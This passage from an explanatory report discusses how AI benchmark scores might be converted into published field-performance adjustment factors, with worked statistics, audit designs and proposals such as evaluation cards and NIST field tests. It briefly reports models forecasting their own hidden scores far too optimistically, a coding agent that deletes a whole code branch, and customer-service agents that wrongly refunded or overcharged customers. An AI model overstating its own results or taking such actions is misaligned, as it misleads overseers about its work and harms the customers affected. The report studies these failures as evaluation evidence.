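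They also argue that developers should plan before release what usage data to record, because a company can't recover data it never recorded. This matters for adjustment factors because a company that logs only the errors users report will have failures to count but no total to divide them by.

Neither proposal has been tested in practice. Lin and colleagues describe their contract as conceptual, and Mukundan and colleagues accept that more paperwork wouldn't by itself show that decisions had improved. A company could fill in either document with vague statements, much as a carmaker could follow Europe's older fuel test rules while its cars burned far more fuel on the road than in the test. The proposals would probably work best where an independent reviewer can reject weak answers.

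### When a headline score is good enough

Buyers often have nothing better than a published score, and ignoring it would be unreasonable. Suppose a company is considering 20 models, and a proper trial of each on its own work would cost $5,000. Testing all 20 would cost $100,000, while using a leaderboard to pick five and testing only those would cost $25,000. A ranking error does little harm here unless it keeps a much better model off the shortlist.

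In METR's maintainer review, the two models with the best test results were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By the maintainers' standard, Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first but GPT-5 tied for last, so a trial would still have been worthwhile for a buyer who had shortlisted both on their test results.

Rankings are most reliable when the gaps are large and every model ran under the same conditions. ARC Prize's standard setup is useful for comparing models, even though few customers would use a model that way. When the top few scores differ by only a point or two, as they often do on older tests, a buyer would do better to treat the models as tied and choose based on price or a small trial.

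Scores are less suitable for decisions that depend on a model's absolute level of performance, such as how many staff a hospital needs to catch the model's errors or how many engineers a manager can move to other work.

The harm a mistake can do also matters. A company that subscribes to a coding assistant for a month because of its benchmark score can cancel if the code is poor, but a student may find it much harder to undo the consequences if a teacher trusts a 98% accurate detector and it is wrong.

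## What a published adjustment factor for AI would contain

No regulator, standards body or AI developer appears to have published or formally proposed a factor that converts AI test scores into field performance. METR's normalisation comes closest, but it came from a study of five models, and METR did not design it to rate new ones. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives engineers some questions to ask when discounting a public score: whether the benchmark resembles their own work, whether the model could have seen the answers, and whether the grader rejects wrong solutions. Jarmak doesn't turn the answers into a universal formula, and prefers that teams rerun the evaluation on their own work.

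A publisher that wanted to go further would need to state at least nine things. The entries below are invented and assume that the publisher has already measured ten coding models.

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Fixing reported bugs in Python web applications |
| Users | Companies with 20 to 200 developers who review every change |
| Outcome | A reviewer accepts the model's first attempt without edits |
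| Test version and setup | Version 3 of a 500-task benchmark, with a named scaffold, one attempt and a one-hour limit |
| Field sample | 200 random tasks per model from 12 companies, January to March |
| Equation | Field performance = 0.70 × test score, for scores from 60% to 90% |
| Prediction interval | 0.53 to 0.87 for a new model |
| Expiry date | Six months after the last field task, or sooner if the test or scaffold changes |
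| Data collection | An independent auditor chose the tasks and hired the reviewers |

Each adjustment factor has to cover a narrow use because performance varies so much between jobs. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from companies that use AI agents in their business, reports scores from 62.0 out of 100 on technology research down to 30.0 on human resources. Performance also depends on the setup. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 on the whole benchmark in Anthropic's Claude Code, but 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex.

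Even a single sentence in the instructions can be part of the setup. In an *OWE-Bench* experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. A factor based on one time limit might therefore not work for another, even if the model never reaches either.

### A worked example

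Suppose the publisher starts with one model. It passes 400 of the 500 test tasks, or 80%. Reviewers then audit 200 of its field tasks and accept 112, or 56%. The ratio is 56 / 80 = 0.70, and its approximate 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × 0.70 × √((1 − 0.56) / 112 + (1 − 0.80) / 400) = 0.09

The ratio could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.79. The first term under the square root, from the field audit, is about eight times as large as the second, from the test. Doubling the test to 1,000 tasks would leave the margin at about 0.09, while doubling the audit to 400 tasks would cut it to about 0.07. AI developers can run more test tasks cheaply, but in this case that would barely narrow the range.

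This calculation treats the tasks as independent. If most of the 200 came from two companies with unusually strict reviewers, the true uncertainty would be larger.

### Multiplier or log-odds?

If a new model scores 90% on the same test, the multiplier gives a predicted field score of 0.70 × 90% = 63%. But the publisher could also describe the first model's result as a change in its odds, which are the number of successes per failure.

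A model with a success rate of 80% has odds of 4, because it succeeds four times for every failure. At 56%, the odds are 112 / 88, or about 1.27. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They fall from 1.39 in the test to 0.24 in the field, a drop of about 1.15. The new model's odds in the test are 9, and its log-odds are 2.20. Subtracting the same 1.15 gives 1.05, which converts to a success rate of 74%.

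| Test score | Multiplier of 0.70 | Deduction of 24 points | Equal shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 16% | 18% |
| 80% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 90% | 63% | 66% | 74% |
| 99% | 69% | 75% | 97% |

A buyer who needs 70% would reject the new model under the multiplier and accept it under the log-odds rule.

The rules make different assumptions about why models do worse in the field. Under the multiplier, reviewers reject 30% of what would have passed the test, however good the model is. That could be right if the rejections come from something the model can't know, such as a company's unwritten conventions. The log-odds rule treats field tasks as a harder version of the test, so a strong enough model overcomes most of the extra difficulty. Results for the image recognition models described earlier fell along lines when plotted on a scale similar to log-odds.

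All three rules fit the first model's data perfectly, because each one turns 80% into 56%. Auditing another thousand of its tasks would measure that one point more precisely but wouldn't favour any rule. To choose between them, the publisher needs a second model with a different test score. If that model scored 90% and reviewers accepted 130 of its 200 field tasks, its field performance would be 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That would count against the log-odds rule, which predicts 74%. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the second model might have a weakness of its own. The publisher would therefore want several models spread across the range of scores.

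A prediction interval for a new model also requires data from more models, because the range of 0.61 to 0.79 applies only to the first one tested. Suppose ten models have an average ratio of 0.70 and, after allowing for sampling error, a standard deviation of 0.08. The formula given earlier then yields a prediction interval of about 0.53 to 0.87 for a new model's ratio. If that model scores 90% on the test, its predicted score in the field is between 48% and 78%.

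### Getting more from a small audit

Human review is the most time-consuming step. If a reviewer needs half an hour per task, reviewing 200 tasks for each of ten models takes 1,000 hours. An automated grader can mark thousands of field tasks with little human labor, but it may be too lenient or too strict.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. For an average, the estimate is:

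field performance = average automatic grade on the unaudited tasks + average of (human grade − automatic grade) on the audited tasks

Suppose the grader passes 76% of 10,000 unaudited field tasks. On 200 audited tasks, it passes 150 (75%) and the reviewers accept 112 (56%), an average difference of −19 points. The method applies this difference to the large sample as a fixed deduction for the grader's errors, giving an estimate of 76 − 19 = 57%. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

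The first model scored 80% on the test. On field tasks, it scored 76% with the automated grader and about 57% with human reviewers. About 4 points of the drop come from the change of tasks and about 19 from the reviewers' stricter standard, so making the benchmark's tasks more realistic would barely narrow the gap unless its grading also changed.

The 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / audited tasks + variance of the automatic grades / unaudited tasks)

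With thousands of unaudited tasks, the second term is close to zero, and the margin depends mostly on how consistently the grader agrees with people. The next table compares three graders. In every row, reviewers accept 112 of the 200 audited tasks, and their grades alone would give a margin of 6.9 points.

| Grader | Tasks on which it disagrees with reviewers | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The one above | 46 of 200 | 6.2 |
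| A better one | 16 of 200 | 3.9 |
| A coin toss | About 100 of 200 | 9.8 |

Reviewers alone would need roughly 250 tasks to reach a margin of 6.2 points, so the first grader saves about 50 audits. The better grader saves about 400. The coin-toss grader makes the estimate less precise than it would be if the grader were ignored.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this last problem by giving the automatic grades a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and choosing the weight from the data. A weight of 0 uses only the human grades, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The first grader's best weight is about 0.63, which would reduce its margin from 6.2 to 5.7 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI evaluation, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased.

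The audited tasks must be a random sample of the same work. If reviewers checked only tasks that customers had complained about, they would find far more faults than usual and the deduction would be too large. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of mismatch between the two samples, but the publisher has to know what the mismatch is. The method estimates field performance only for the model that did the work, but it makes each point on the publisher's graph of test scores against field performance cheaper to measure.

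### A general-purpose model has no single field

People use the same model to write code, draft letters and ask about symptoms, so it has no single field performance for a universal factor to predict. A factor could still work for a narrower use, such as bug fixes at mid-sized software companies, but other uses would be left without a number.

The work grows quickly as a publisher covers more uses. Ten uses with ten models each and 200 audits per model would take 20,000 audits, or 10,000 hours of expert time at half an hour each, and the publisher would have to repeat much of that work when the factors expired. Publishers would realistically cover only a few popular uses. For the rest, publishing nothing would be better than offering a default multiplier, because nobody would know whether the default was too high or too low.

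A vendor could still quote the coding factor to sell a legal assistant. But if the published factor states that it is for coding, quoting it this way would be a misleading claim of the kind the FTC pursued against Workado.

### The gap differs from model to model

In *OWE-Bench*, the average gap between scores on visible and hidden cases was 18 points. For most models it was between 10 and 22 points, but for Gemini 4 Argon it was 35. Deducting the average of 18 would leave Argon's estimate 17 points too high. The average gap also varied by field, from 13 points in physical engineering to 22 in scientific computing. Gaps between tests and actual use could easily vary more than these do.

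Since a prediction interval doesn't cover a model that is unlike all the earlier ones, the publisher could audit a small sample of field tasks from each new model before applying the factor to it. Suppose the multiplier predicts a 63% acceptance rate and reviewers accept only 23 of 50 tasks, or 46%. The margin of error is about 14 points, so even the top of the range, 60%, is below the prediction, and the publisher should withhold the factor until it has audited more tasks. A developer whose models regularly beat the prediction could apply for its own factor with field data, as American carmakers can for electric cars.

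Asking the model how well its work will hold up doesn't seem to work yet, although it would take less effort. *OWE-Bench* asked each model to forecast its hidden scores from a log of its run. All fourteen were too optimistic, by 21 points on average, and their 80% intervals contained the true score in only 55% of runs. Extra checking didn't help much either. Agents that were given another hour and told to validate every change held back more changes but scored no better on the hidden cases.

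### Developers would control the data

A developer that supplies its own field data could choose its most satisfied customers or leave out a bad month. Current reporting practices give little reason for trust. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where developers and outside parties had both reported scores for the same pair, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce the result, and the developers supplied none.

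But developers often don't have the field data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a review of 87 papers, explains that a developer may not know what its model is doing at a customer's company unless the customer tells them. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also block sharing. Some staff use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

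This makes the companies that use AI a better source than the companies that make it. An independent auditor could pick random tasks at each participating company and have reviewers grade them on site, so that only the grades are shared outside the company. Participation would still be voluntary, and a company that had just had an embarrassing failure would be less likely to take part.

NIST has begun something similar for the test half of the factor. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which NIST tests models on data it keeps hidden from developers. The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Hidden data make the laboratory score more trustworthy, but the field audit is still needed.

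Independent auditing therefore only partly resolves this objection. It prevents a developer from choosing the tasks, but it depends on access that companies can refuse.

### A printed number invites false confidence

A buyer who reads "63% in the field" may forget that the range is 48% to 78%. A corrected figure looks final, especially if a public body issues it, so buyers might trust it too much. The 90% they see now is further from the truth, but most people know that a test score only measures performance on the test.

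The publisher could print the range without the midpoint, in terms a manager can use, such as "reviewers would probably accept between 48 and 78 of every 100 changes". *Deployment-complete benchmarking* recommends that benchmarks report which actions the evidence supports, how much ambiguity remains and what it would cost to resolve it. For the model in the example, the publisher could state on a label that the evidence supports using it when a developer reviews every change, but not letting it merge its own code.

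Buyers might still misread a label like this. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who buy AI read such ranges correctly, and the experiments on fuel economy labels suggest that a sizeable minority wouldn't. Testing a draft label on a few hundred purchasing managers before releasing it would be fairly cheap.

### Why not test locally?

NIOSH dropped its deratings once employers could test the fit of earplugs on each worker, and a company can already test an AI model on its own work. In the example, the published range for a new model is about 15 points either side of 63%. A company would get about the same margin by auditing 40 of its own tasks, which would take a reviewer 20 hours at half an hour per task.

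The local result would also be more relevant. The factor's prediction interval covers differences between models but not between companies, so the true range for any one company is wider than the range on the label. This objection seems right for a company that can spare the 20 hours.

A factor can still be worth publishing because many buyers share it. If 1,000 companies each audited 40 tasks, they would review 40,000 in total, while the publisher would review 2,000 to cover ten models. Small firms without a spare reviewer would benefit most, as would anyone shortlisting models before getting access to them. A company whose work closely resembles the field sample could also combine the published estimate with its own 40 audits. This would reduce its margin of error from about 15 points to about 11, as if it had audited 80 tasks.

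### Other ways to report the gap

Several other proposals would give buyers more information than a test score without an equation that predicts field performance.

| Option | Does it estimate field performance? | Does it cover a model with no field data? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment factor | Yes, as a range | Yes, if the model resembles earlier ones |
| Two figures side by side | Yes | No |
| Evaluation card | No | Yes |
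| Published run logs | No, but they can reveal likely problems | Yes |
| Trial with users | Yes, including the gain over working without AI | No |

Publishing two figures side by side would be the easiest way to start. After the first audit in the example, the publisher could print "passed automated tests: 80%" and "accepted by reviewers: 56% (112 of 200)". This avoids the choice between a multiplier and log-odds, and readers can see how small the audit was. However, a newly released model won't have the second figure until someone audits it, and by then many buyers will have decided.

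An evaluation card is a structured record of how someone produced a score. Reuel and colleagues built a system that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run, and traces each headline score to a specific test. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, to one evaluation firm's report of accuracy on a 500-problem version. The system also flags missing settings and scores that differ between sources.

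An adjustment factor would need something like these cards, although the cards themselves would not estimate field performance. When more than one organisation had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. If one laboratory reports 80% and another 85% for the same model, a multiplier of 0.70 gives 56% or 59.5%, and the buyer cannot tell which score the factor's publisher meant. The median benchmark has only about a tenth of the documentation that the cards call for.

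Run logs contain more detail because they record each step an agent took. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need them to check whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability would carry over to actual use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous along the way. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the code may both score zero, but no company would consider them equally risky. In one set of customer service tests, logs showed that some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

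Reading logs costs much less than running new evaluations, and the maintainers of SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have started to release them. The logs are most useful to a buyer with the skill to interpret them. A log can show that an agent repeatedly got stuck on pop-up windows, for example, but the buyer still has to know how often its own staff would run into the same problem. Test logs also omit anything that happens only in the field.

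Trials with users measure the most. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure several outcomes for each group of users over time, including how well people later work without the AI. They imagine a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant whose vendor reports 89% on coding tests and 32% faster completion of tickets. Senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the software's end users have different goals, and the vendor's two numbers don't show how the assistant would affect each group. The assistant might speed up the junior engineers while giving the security engineers more faults to find.

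Mondal and Bhardwaj would allow a single summary score for decisions, but warn that averaging can hide harm to particular groups. An adjustment factor has the same weakness. The best argument for using one is that a trial of this kind could take months and would have to be repeated for a substantially different model.

### NIST's field tests

The US government has already tried a small version of the comparison that an adjustment factor would need. NIST's ARIA programme tests the same AI application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators give it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it in realistic settings. NIST designed the programme to trace a task across these three levels of testing and connect what an AI system can do to its effects on users.

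Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The field testers chatted with an application to plan a trip, plan a meal or learn about a TV series without spoilers, then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators labelled the conversations. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.

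| Application | Model testing | Field testing |
|---|---|---|
| A (travel planning) | 0.72 | 2.36 |
| B (TV without spoilers) | 2.29 | 4.29 |
| C (meal planning) | 6.30 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing scores between applications, because each did a different task. Within a single application, the risk measured with real people can be higher or lower than with fixed prompts. A and B looked riskier with real people, while C looked much safer. The field scores include the testers' opinions, which the model-testing scores don't, but the annotators' labels alone show the same pattern (3.06, 3.58 and 3.56 in the field).

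The most likely explanation for C is that its fixed prompts were unusually difficult. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, for someone with coeliac disease and for someone who wanted the food "the more raw, the better". Field testers asked about their own diets, which were probably simpler. With different prompts, the correction for C might have gone in the opposite direction. The TV task had only three fixed prompts, so these scores come from far too few prompts to fit a factor to, but the pairing of test and field results for the same application is worth copying.

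NIST's more recent work leaves the measuring to individual organisations. Rao and colleagues report that experts at NIST's workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft that was open for comments until October, sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment of an AI system's real-world impact. These assessments will be hard to compare because each organisation designs its own. If enough of them recorded the same outcome for the same use, along with the model's test score and setup, a publisher could pool the results and fit a factor without running every audit itself.
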